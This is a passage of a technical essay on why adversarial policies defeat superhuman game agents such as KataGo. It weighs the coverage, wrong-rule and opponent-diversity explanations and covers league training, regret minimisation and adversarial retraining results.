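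Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of chess players that shared one AlphaZero-style network. All but one of the players earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from the most similar teammate. The team solved more puzzles of the kind that confuse chess engines than ordinary AlphaZero did. The player without a bonus also solved more than AlphaZero, which suggests that it benefited from its teammates' wider experience. The team's best player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. Puzzles are a good test of how an agent handles unusual positions, but they do not test whether an opponent could force those positions in a game.

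All these methods depend on what the designers think to vary. OpenAI's one-on-one bot lost to players who got a magic wand early because none of the item builds its engineers had approved included one. KataGo's developers could have started games from ring positions at any time, but they did so only after learning from the adversary's games which positions to use.

### Why missing visits cannot be the whole explanation

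After the opening, nearly every position in a new game of Go is one that KataGo has never encountered, and it plays most of them better than any human. Unvisited positions therefore cannot explain KataGo's losses by themselves, because they also make up most of the games it wins. Failure must also depend on how well the network generalises from the positions it did see.

The sports experiments support this objection. Gleave and colleagues tested their victims against opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents were very different from anything in training, and the random ones produced activations almost as unusual as the adversary's. Both kinds of opponent won 30% to 50% of games in a penalty shootout, but less than 1% in sumo and in the game with the runner. TiZero also did reasonably well from random positions. In most of these games, unfamiliar situations alone did not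 make the agent fail, and it took a search to find the ones that did.

Human players have little experience of large rings either. If Wu is right about how rare they are, many professionals have never fought over one in an important game. Yet Pelrine thought that even a near-beginner might have saved KataGo's ring. So a player can understand a position after seeing very few examples of it.

A defender can accept all of this and argue more narrowly that coverage explains why a mistake survives, whatever caused it. Every network generalises badly somewhere. Training will usually remove the resulting mistake if it comes up often in self-play and the other copy punishes it, but a mistake that almost never comes up can last through millions of games while the agent improves at everything else. This seems right to me, and it fits the arithmetic and how quickly KataGo's predictions changed once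 rings became more common in its training.

It still leaves open how many examples would have been enough. Researchers could train several copies of the same network with rings in 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of games and attack each copy with the same budget. If rarity was the main problem, the attacks should succeed much less often as rings become more common. Wu's explanation suggests that the answer also depends on the network. He thinks KataGo learned a simple way of counting liberties that fails on large rings, and that a correct method would be harder to learn and use more of the network's capacity. As long as the simple method works in more than 99.9% of games, replacing it would do little to improve the network's results in training, even if the remaining games number in the tens of thousands.

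## The view that the network learned a wrong rule

KataGo's mistake about large rings may have survived because large rings are rare. Wu's theory of a faulty liberty count is also meant to explain what the mistake is and why a network would make that particular mistake.

### Counting liberties around a ring

KataGo's network is mostly convolutional. Each layer calculates new values for every point from the previous layer's values at that point and the points right next to it. Most information therefore travels one point per layer and needs many layers to cross the board. Wu compares this to a game of telephone in a comment on the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*.

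He suggests that training could easily produce a simple method for counting a group's liberties. At each stone, the network takes the count arriving from one side of the group, adds any liberties next to that stone, and passes the total to the other side. If a count of 3 arrives from the east and the stone has one liberty to the north, the network passes 4 to the west.

This diagram shows part of a larger board. X, A and B are black stones, O is a white stone, and a dot is an empty point.

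```
O O O . O O O
O X X A X X O
O X O O O X O
O X . O O X O
O X O O O X .
O X X X X B O
O O O O O O O
```

The black ring has three liberties: one above A, one to the right of the ring and one inside it. Suppose the network estimates the total at A by adding A's own liberty to the counts that arrive from the left and from the right, and that a count moves one stone per step:

| Steps | Total at A with the ring complete | Total at A if B is white |
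|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 32 | 13 | 3 |
| 40 | 15 | 3 |

The total is correct after 5 steps. By step 12, the two liberties away from A have arrived a second time, from the opposite direction. By step 16, A's own liberty has returned from both directions, and the total keeps growing with every lap.

If B is white, the ring has a gap at one corner. The black stones are still a single group with the same three liberties, and the white stones inside still cannot get out, because stones do not connect diagonally. But the group now has two ends, so a count cannot go around it twice.

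A real network may be less crude than this. It learns a separate calculation for each layer, so it could stop adding after a while. But to handle every ring correctly, it needs to track which liberties it has already counted. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a set of connected points and forget to record which points it has visited. The code is shorter and works on shapes that branch like a tree, but it fails on loops. Small rings cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape.

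In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu adds that the wrong rule often gives the right answer even for large rings, because many of them have enough liberties or eyes to live anyway. So only some of the few rings that appear in training would expose the error.

One commenter on the LessWrong post saw KataGo's failure as evidence against the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same natural concepts, since few concepts are as clear as a liberty. Wu replied that two simple concepts are involved. One is the number of different empty points next to a group, and the other is roughly the running total passed from stone to stone. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second is easier to compute, and ordinary games contain very little data to distinguish them.

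### Liberties or eyes

KataGo's input already includes some counts of liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones, according to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the rival engine Leela Zero. KataGo's problem is therefore less likely to be just a failure to count liberties.

Wu's comment on that study suggests that the network might be counting "fighting liberties", his term for the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Strong players care more about these than about literal liberties. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent has to make a preparatory move first. The number of fighting liberties depends on the surrounding fight, so a network may well estimate it with a collection of rough rules instead of a single exact one.

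He thinks the network double counts eyes in the same way, and that eyes would be easier to study. A network that passes a partial count of eyes around a ring could wrongly count two or more. In training, groups with two or more eyes almost always live, whatever surrounds them. Extra liberties have a less predictable effect, because a group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes and the groups around it are safe. Double-counted eyes would therefore explain particularly well why KataGo treats doomed rings as almost invulnerable.

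In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another rule that rings break. An eye is usually false, meaning that it won't keep a group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But in a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group that loops back on itself lives with two eyes that look false. A network that relied on this rule would underestimate how safe the ring is. The cyclic attack works because KataGo overestimates it, so the false-eye rule can't explain the attack.

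Wu said in the LessWrong discussion that he was over 70% confident in the general explanation, and he said in the interview that people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

### Why the right rule would need no ring examples

Unlike the coverage view, Wu's account implies that a player who had learned the right rule would need no practice with rings. A beginner who knows what a liberty is can count a ring's liberties without having seen a ring before.

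Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur can defend against the cyclic attacks they studied almost every time. The simplest defence is to capture the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. In the diagram, Black can do this immediately by playing on the empty point inside.

The comparison with humans is a little unfair because people learn the definition of a liberty from a teacher or a book, while the network has to infer everything from moves and results. Wu also notes that the two-headed dragon fools people at first. They usually understand it quickly once someone explains it, but he thinks networks need many more examples.

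For some of his evidence, Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and broke the ring without letting the stones inside escape, as changing B does in the diagram. The misjudgement went away in position after position, whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside it. His explanation had been doubted in the LessWrong post because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a surrounded group. Wu replied that this supported his explanation, since KataGo failed consistently only when the ring was closed.

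These edits show that the closed ring matters, but they don't favor the wrong-rule view over the coverage view. Breaking a ring also turns a rare kind of position into a common one, so KataGo should do better whichever view is correct.

Wu also tested positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which were trained independently of KataGo, and all three badly misjudged rings. He thinks the cyclic adversary's low win rates against the first two may partly reflect their style of play, since an engine that plays to maximize its winning margin tends to leave more of its opponent's moves unanswered, which gives an attacker more time.

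Shapes other than rings also cause such errors. Wu mentions older positions in which Leela Zero could not tell that a large group was one move from capture. He concludes that networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" that almost always work. If so, a network that learned to handle rings could still have rules that fail on other rare shapes.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the mistake in the activations of KataGo's network. They made pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one without. They broke the ring by recolouring one stone or two neighbouring stones, or by moving one stone one point. The best move and the safety of every group stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

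Layer 26 of the network has 256 channels, each holding one value for every point on the board. Two or three channels, especially two labelled M4 and K15, differed clearly between the positions with and without a ring. The difference covered the whole board, not just the area around the changed stone. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable.

The researchers found this pattern in a position they constructed, in one from a game between a researcher and KataGo, and in one based on a game by the adversary. It was weaker in the last position, where the ring was actually safe. As a control, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken. The two channels showed no unusual difference, so they were not simply reacting to any small change on the board.

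They then compared nine versions of the network from different points in KataGo's training, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. On a ring position, those two differed from the network in the original attack much more than the other versions did. The differences were small in the early layers and became pronounced from about layer 21. At layer 26, training on rings had changed the same channels that breaking the ring changed.

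This is good evidence that KataGo processes closed rings differently from nearly identical groups, but it does not show double counting. M4 and K15 might respond to the network's evaluation of a group as safe, however it was calculated. Wang and colleagues warn that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem, since differences between the networks begin several layers earlier. The comparison also covers only a handful of positions.

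A stronger test would be to change the values in those channels and see whether KataGo's evaluation of the ring also changes. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* used this kind of method on ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board with repeated threats to capture it. A stone in the right place can break the ladder and save the group. The study found a small part of Leela Zero that caused its evaluation of such stones, including one very important channel near the start of the network. A similar study of rings could check directly whether KataGo counts the same eyes or liberties more than once.

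### A transformer makes the same mistake

All the engines known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack used convolutional networks, although for closed-source engines this is only probable. If passing information from neighbour to neighbour causes the problem, a network that can connect distant points directly might avoid it.

A transformer can do this because it divides the board into small patches, and any patch can receive information from any other within a single layer. Wu said in the LessWrong discussion that he had no idea whether a transformer would handle rings better, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go. Tseng and colleagues then built one by replacing the convolutional part of KataGo with a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. They kept KataGo's inputs and outputs and trained it with a similar self-play method.

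Training took the equivalent of 563 days on a single V100 graphics chip, starting with a 4-layer transformer and moving to 8 and then 16 layers. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the finished engine plays at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, the engine lost the other game after going wrong in the flying dagger opening, then won a rematch in which the professional agreed to avoid that opening.

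The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer when the transformer used 512 visits. The transformer is well below its full strength at that setting, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so even a few wins suggest that the transformer shares KataGo's weakness. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by playing the attack himself.

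The adversary's extra training took 409 chip-days, about 73% of what the transformer had used, and the adversary had already trained for far longer than that against KataGo. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the weakness exists than that an attacker could easily find it from scratch.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional engine with the same settings. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary had found was not specific to transformers. Both engines became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they trained and got stronger. At the same playing strength, the transformer was slightly harder to exploit, so its design may help a little.

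The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13 × 13 board, and it misjudged a ring that the researchers constructed on an 11 × 11 board, even with 512 visits. If its 16 layers were too few to follow a large ring, a smaller board should have helped. A slightly deeper transformer is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out a much deeper one or a different design. Their transformer also had only a few percent of KataGo's training compute. KataGo now supports transformers, so researchers could repeat the test with more training.

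A mixture of the two designs does somewhat better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. In tests based on 24 games that the cyclic adversary had played against KataGo, ResTNet's mean squared error on ring positions was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for a convolutional network. ResTNet was much less confidently wrong, but if the estimates run from −1 to +1, as AlphaZero's do, a network that rated every position 0 would have had a slightly lower error of 1. The tests also used fixed positions, and a new adversary might have found positions where ResTNet's error was larger.

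The transformer experiment shows that this weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. The network may still have learned a wrong rule, because a transformer could learn one too, perhaps a different one from KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem. An opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may give the network too little incentive to explore, so it settles on a way of judging groups that fails on rings. ResTNet complicates this explanation a little because, according to Tseng and colleagues, it learned from existing games instead of playing itself. A network can evidently misjudge rings without any self-play of its own, although the games it learns from may have the same lack of variety.

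## The view that one opponent is not enough

If self-play gives a network too little incentive to explore, as Tseng and colleagues suspect, the agent needs different opponents. A copy of the agent shares its blind spots and trains to win in general, so the copy may never try the one plan that would beat the agent.

Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. One is to train the agent against many different opponents, including some used only to find its weaknesses. The other is to use a learning rule that aims directly for a Nash equilibrium. Most of this work began as an attempt to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies, which is a different problem.

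### Cycling and forgetting

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as one where A always beats C if A beats B and B beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, so the assumption fails there.

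Take again the player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Suppose that each update multiplies a move's share by one plus its average score against the current mixture. Paper scores +0.3, so its share rises to 39%. Rock scores −0.1 and falls to 45%, and scissors scores −0.2 and falls to 16%. Repeating the update gives:

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
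|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 13% | 63% | 24% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 33% | 1% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 13 | 94% | 1% | 5% | 0.90 |

Version 13 loses 0.35 points a game to version 4 and is three times as exploitable as the player who started, even though every version beats the one before it and the player seems to improve all the time. More training would not help, because the player spirals away from the equilibrium, and smaller steps only slow this down. The product of the three shares is largest at the equilibrium, where they are equal. An update multiplies that product by three factors of the form (1 + score). Because the scores add up to zero, the factors multiply to less than 1, so the product shrinks.

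DeepMind calls an agent's loss of skill against its earlier versions "forgetting", and describes the agent as "chasing its tail". In its StarCraft II example, Immortals beat Stalkers, Stalkers beat the flying Void Rays, and Void Rays beat Immortals, which cannot shoot at air units. If an agent finds a strategy based on one of these units easier to improve than the others, it practises that strategy more. The others then look worse, partly because the agent plays them badly, and it abandons strategies that would have worked with practice.

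Go is probably less prone to such cycles, which often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information. Go has neither, so a perfect player would never need to randomise. KataGo's weakness doesn't look like forgetting either, since the early network that resisted the finished ring attack probably did so because it made needless defensive moves. For Go, the more relevant part of this view is that no opponent in KataGo's self-play was set up to beat KataGo in particular.

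### Older versions as opponents

An agent needs only a few strategies to beat its immediate predecessor, so it can forget the others. Berner and colleagues call this danger "strategy collapse". The simplest remedy is to keep playing old versions, as OpenAI Five did in a fifth of its training games.

Each earlier version i has a score qᵢ, and the training system picks it with a probability pᵢ that is proportional to e^qᵢ. Every ten iterations, the current agent joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. When an earlier version wins a game, its score stays the same. When it loses, its score becomes

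qᵢ − 0.01 / (N × pᵢ)

where N is the number of versions in the pool.

Dividing by pᵢ compensates for how often a version plays. If a version plays half as often, its score drops twice as much per defeat, so the average rate at which the score falls depends only on the share of their games that the current agent wins. Suppose that in a pool of 100 the agent always beats version A and beats version B half the time. After 20,000 games against the pool, A's score has fallen by about 2 and B's by about 1, so B plays roughly 2.7 times as often as A. When the agent improves quickly, its oldest opponents almost disappear from training, so it meets a narrower range of opponents than when it improves slowly.

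In fictitious self-play, every opponent is an earlier version of the system. The system picks one uniformly at random before each game and plays against it until the game ends. The convergence proof for fictitious play covers the whole collection of versions, so to rely on it, a user would have to deploy them all and pick one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate their average.

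Vinyals and colleagues found that fictitious self-play wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. It also gives the agent little reward for learning to counter a rare strategy that defeats it. If one of 900 opponents wins every game, the agent's average win rate falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

### Choosing opponents by solving a game

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) treat the choice of opponents as a game of its own. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles, keeps a collection of policies for each player, starting with one that moves at random. It plays the policies against one another, records the average results in a table, and uses the table to compute a meta-strategy, which is a list of probabilities for picking each policy. It then trains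 a new policy against frozen opponents drawn from the meta-strategy, adds it to the collection, fills in the table's missing results and repeats.

Several older methods are special cases. Putting all the probability on the latest opponent gives a form of self-play, and spreading it equally over all earlier policies gives fictitious play. In a two-player game, using a Nash equilibrium of the table gives the double oracle algorithm.

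In rock-paper-scissors, a double oracle algorithm that starts with only rock will add paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors next. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can gain anything against that mix, so the algorithm stops with an exploitability of zero.

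Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium eventually, but in the worst case it has to list every strategy in the game, as it did here. Each addition also requires a full training run. The ring adversary used about 14% of KataGo's training compute. At that rate, 100 additions would take 14 times the compute used to train KataGo, and 100 strategies is a tiny number for Go.

The guarantee also requires each new policy to be a true best response. If training misses an exploit, as it did when Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against their chess agent, the algorithm can stop too early. Lanctot and colleagues add that policies trained against an equilibrium mixture may not cope with parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches, the same gap the coverage view describes. They therefore give every policy in the collection a minimum probability.

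### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong StarCraft II agents. It compared its solution to practising with friends, who don't need to be good against everybody because their job is to expose one player's flaws.

AlphaStar's league had twelve learning agents, four for each of the three races. In each group of four, one main agent had to beat every opponent, one main exploiter attacked the main agents, and two league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could handle. Frozen copies of all of them stayed in the league as opponents.

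| Agent | Whom it plays | When a frozen copy joins the league | Does it reset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% past players of all kinds; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some games against their past versions while it wins less than 20% | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time |
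| League exploiter | Past players of all kinds | When it beats all of them in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | With 25% probability |

When a main agent plays past players, the system favours those that beat it most often. It gives each opponent a weight of (1 − w)^p, where w is the agent's chance of winning and p is a setting that the designers choose. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25 and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the first plays 25 times as often. The system never picks an opponent that the agent always beats. This weighting brings training closer to improving the agent's worst result than its average. Vinyals and colleagues considered this important because a high average can hide an easy exploit.

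A reset returns an exploiter to the network trained to imitate human games. By then the main agents can train against a frozen copy of the exploiter, so continuing with the same strategy would add little. Starting over makes the exploiter more likely to find a different one. It also means the exploiter doesn't have to become a sound player, since a specialist strategy can be useful even if it is easy to beat.

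This takes a lot of computing. Each of the twelve agents used the same amount of hardware for 44 days, so three-quarters of it went to exploiters. The league also depended heavily on human data. In a smaller test, agents that learned without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for those that used all of it. Exploiters that start from human play may be good at finding weaknesses a human might find, but less suited to finding something like the ring attack, which no human is known to have used before an adversary with random initial weights discovered it.

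### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in a simplified setting with one map and only Protoss players. When the league contained only main agents, their rating was 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

They also measured relative population performance, which is the expected result between two leagues when each plays the mixture of its members that is hardest to beat. It rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Vinyals and colleagues use this as a measure of exploitability, but it only counts attackers already in the two leagues, so it does not show how the main agents would do against a new adversary with time to study them.

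Another test left out the exploiters and varied how the main agents chose their opponents. The last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | About 70% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | About 70% |
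| Half latest, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Naive self-play came within 21 points of the best rating, but at a typical point in training it lost more than half its games to some earlier version of itself. The two methods that played only against past versions forgot much less but were hundreds of points weaker. Mixing self-play with games against past versions avoided both problems. This is good evidence that forgetting happens in StarCraft II and that a rating can fail to show it.

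In the full league, the main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and the main agents improved against 17 strategies they had not trained against. The researchers had picked those strategies from human play, so they too are a mild test. The ladder games did not test exploitation either, since AlphaStar's opponents did not know whom they were facing.

About three million cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A involved at least one exploiter, compared with only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters made up most of the learning agents, but that cannot account for a ratio of 15,000 to 1. The main agents' results against one another were almost perfectly transitive, as one would expect if cycles fade with skill.

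It is hard to say in general which opponents a league should contain. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) note in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* that diversity has no widely accepted definition. They distinguish between opponents that behave differently and opponents that get different results against the same players. A player that moves at random behaves very differently from KataGo, but training against it would improve KataGo little.

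Keeping only the strongest opponents could be a mistake too. AlphaHoldem, a poker agent, trains against a fixed number of past versions of itself and drops those with the lowest ratings (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, *AlphaExploitem*, 2026). A Go league with that rule might well drop the ring adversary, which loses to almost everyone except KataGo.

### Regret minimisation in poker

Poker researchers have mostly used learning rules that come with a proof about exploitability instead. The central idea is regret, which is how much more a player would have scored with the best single strategy in hindsight than with what it actually played.

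One such rule is regret matching. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper, for a score of −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. After each round, the player adds the new regrets to the running totals and chooses among the moves with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

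A short calculation shows why this works in a two-player zero-sum game. Let ū be the first player's average score over many games, and let π̄ and σ̄ be the two players' average strategies. Per game, the players' regrets are

first player: max over π of u(π, σ̄) − ū

second player: ū − min over σ of u(π̄, σ)

When we add the two players' regrets, ū cancels, leaving the gap between a best response to σ̄ and a best response to π̄. This gap is the total exploitability of the two average strategies. If each player's regret is at most 0.01 points a game, best responses can gain at most 0.02 in total, and this limit shrinks to zero as the regrets do.

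Counterfactual regret minimisation, introduced in 2007, minimises regret separately at each decision point and weights the results so that low regret at every point means low regret over the whole game. Regret minimisation was a major component of Libratus, an expert-level program for no-limit poker.

The proof applies to the average strategy and assumes that the program can store a separate strategy for each decision point. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems that arise when a neural network replaces this table of strategies. The most direct version learns from very noisy estimates. A later one, ESCHER, removes much of the noise but has to explore by moving at random, so it seldom reaches many of the situations that matter. Lisý and Bowling's tests of poker programs also showed that aiming for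 an equilibrium does not guarantee getting close to one.

### DeepNash and a moving reference

Pulling the strategy towards a fixed reference, which researchers call regularisation, can also stop the cycling. If the player in the rock-paper-scissors example also moves a fifth of the way towards an even mixture after every update, its exploitability after 13 updates is 0.09 instead of 0.90.

That works so well partly because an even mixture happens to be the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. In most games, a pull towards a fixed reference makes the strategy settle somewhere other than the equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by moving the reference. Its agent, DeepNash, plays Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture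 the other's flag.

The method has three steps. The first changes the reward r for a pair of actions a and b to

r − η log(π(a) / ρ(a)) + η log(σ(b) / τ(b))

where π and σ are the two players' current policies, ρ and τ are their reference policies, and η sets the strength of the pull. A player pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than its reference does, and its opponent receives that amount, so the game is still zero-sum. In the second step, the players learn in this modified game until they settle down. In the third, the policies they have reached become the new references, and the process starts again.

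Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails; the first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Both players' reference policies start at 99.9% heads. With η at 0.2, the first player settles at 90% heads and the second at 26%. Solving again with those policies as the new references gives 47% and 39%, already close to the equilibrium of 50% each.

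In simple games like this one, the sequence provably converges to an equilibrium. The latest policy itself converges, so there is no need to keep or average old versions. DeepNash approximates the exact steps with a neural network, and its designers had to filter out unlikely actions and obvious mistakes. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players and over 97% of its games overall against eight existing programs.

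Those results show that DeepNash is strong on average, but they do not measure its exploitability. Perolat and colleagues say that estimating a best response during training is computationally intractable in Stratego, so they avoided any method that needs one. A separately trained adversary could still provide a lower bound on exploitability, as one did for KataGo.

### When simpler training does as well

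Rudolph and colleagues tested whether the specialised methods reduce exploitability. They used five games small enough that exploitability can be calculated exactly: a version of Liar's Dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on a 3 × 3 board where players cannot see each other's moves. These games still have between 6 million and 27 million distinct decision points.

They compared fictitious play, policy-space response oracles, ESCHER and DeepNash's algorithm with three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make successful actions more likely. One of these was PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with three runs each, then repeated the best five with ten new runs each, for 7,000 runs in total.

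None of the specialised methods did better than the simpler policy-gradient methods. ESCHER was never competitive. Response oracles did poorly in most games, but they sometimes found an exact equilibrium in one. Fictitious play and DeepNash's algorithm occasionally matched the policy-gradient methods but usually did worse.

This seriously challenges the claim that an agent needs a varied population. It fits better with the case for regularisation, because the policy-gradient methods also limit the size of each update and reward the agent for keeping its choices random. Rudolph and colleagues used a stronger reward for randomness than is usual in one-player problems. They suspect that these methods did badly in earlier comparisons because they were poorly set up.

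They do not claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are similar. They tested only one method from each specialised family and stopped every run after 10 million steps, when longer training might still have helped. The games are also tiny compared with Go or Dota 2. In Dota 2, OpenAI Five used PPO with a reward for randomness, and one team still beat it ten times in a row.

Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, found that training an agent against its past versions can slow its learning. Big 2 is a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. Against three copies of the strongest hand-written program, an agent trained against its current self won 43.5% of its games, while one trained against its past versions won 40.6%. Patwa suggests that playing old versions wastes games on mistakes the agent has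 already learned to punish.

With 1,000 games per test, a difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. But current self-play also did better against two weaker programs, and did so again with a different learning algorithm. This agrees with AlphaStar's ratings, where naive self-play was far ahead of fictitious self-play. However, each result comes from a single training run on a laptop, and nobody trained an exploiter against these agents, so the results provide little evidence about the worst case.

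The fighting-game experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* do include trained exploiters. Two copies of the same Street Fighter character fought each other, and the researchers trained separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen. They then froze the highest-rated agents from each method and trained an exploiter against each one:

| Training method | Best rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
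|---|---|---|
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Current opponent only | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |

The league agents were rated much higher than agents that trained only against their current opponent, but they were about as easy to exploit. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently with a simple strategy of defending and using well-timed low kicks.

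These agents were not very strong. The game's built-in computer player, with ratings of 1,395 and 1,541, was rated higher than most of them. The league had only four learning agents per side and ran on a single server, so the experiment cannot show what a league of AlphaStar's size would achieve in this game. But it shows that including exploiters in training does not guarantee that an exploiter trained afterwards will fail, even when the league trains for about 14 times as many steps as the simplest method.

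The same work also introduced Nash-DQN, which estimates the value of every pair of actions and calculates an equilibrium at each step. The researchers tested it on five Atari games and a volleyball game. In all but one of the games, a newly trained exploiter did not come out ahead of Nash-DQN's best agent. Adding an exploiter during training made the agent harder to exploit in only one of the six games. In the boxing game, self-play sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner. Average opponents might never reach it there, but an exploiter that learned to do so beat it heavily.

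### A league for Go

The most informative test for KataGo would be to train one Go engine by ordinary self-play and another in a full league, with the same total compute. New adversaries would then get the same budget to attack each engine. A third engine could use a method that aims directly at an equilibrium. None of the evidence above includes such a test. Training KataGo against the known ring attack is a narrower remedy, because the designers already know which weakness to fix.

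A league's exploiters would need enough time to find the rings. The original adversary spent hundreds of millions of training steps on simpler tricks before it relied on rings. AlphaStar's rule resets a main exploiter as soon as it beats the main agents in 70% of its games. In Go, that rule could repeatedly reset exploiters while they were still winning with simpler tricks. The main agent would learn to stop those tricks, which might push later exploiters towards rings, but they might also run out of time first.

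The test would take less compute on a small board, and it could help separate the explanations. If the exploiters found rings and the main agent then resisted new adversaries, KataGo's problem was probably a lack of suitable opponents. If the exploiters found rings but new adversaries kept winning with slightly different ones, a more likely cause would be how the network generalises. If the exploiters never found rings, the result would mainly show how hard it is for a league to search a game as large as Go.

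## Whether known gaps can be closed by training on them

KataGo's developers already know about the ring attack, so they can put rings into its training without paying for a league to search for them. Researchers call this adversarial training, which means training an agent on attacks, or on positions taken from attacks, so that it learns to resist them. Each of the four views predicts something about how well this should work:

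| View | What it predicts about repair |
|---|---|
| Stronger play leaves fewer gaps | Ordinary training would close the gap eventually, and beating each stronger network should take a larger share of that network's own training compute |
| Self-play does not visit the positions where it fails | Adding the missing positions should fix them quickly, but leave gaps wherever positions are still missing |
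| The network learned a wrong rule | The network may learn exceptions for the rings it sees and still fail on slightly different ones |
| One opponent is not enough | Training against one attack should stop that attack, but lasting protection should need many different attackers |

Under any of the last three views, a repaired network could still lose to a new attack, so it matters how different that attack has to be from the old ones and how hard it is to find.

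### Starting self-play from ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy to start 0.08% of its self-play games. Both players were still copies of the same network. Go players online kept finding other rings that KataGo misjudged, and Tseng and colleagues report that the developers added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. After two months, Wu wrote that KataGo's predictions were still improving with each new network, although some kinds of ring were harder for it to learn than others.

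By May 2023 the original adversary almost never won. The researchers then fine-tuned it by continuing its training against the repaired KataGo. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that the fine-tuned adversary won 188 of 400 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 when KataGo had 100,000. The adversary still captured a ring, but now built it at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

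The researchers attacked two later networks in the same way. This table gives the training that each new adversary needed, in days on a single V100 graphics chip:

| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | New training for the adversary | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2,223 chip-days, from scratch | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
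| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 chip-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 chip-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 chip-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

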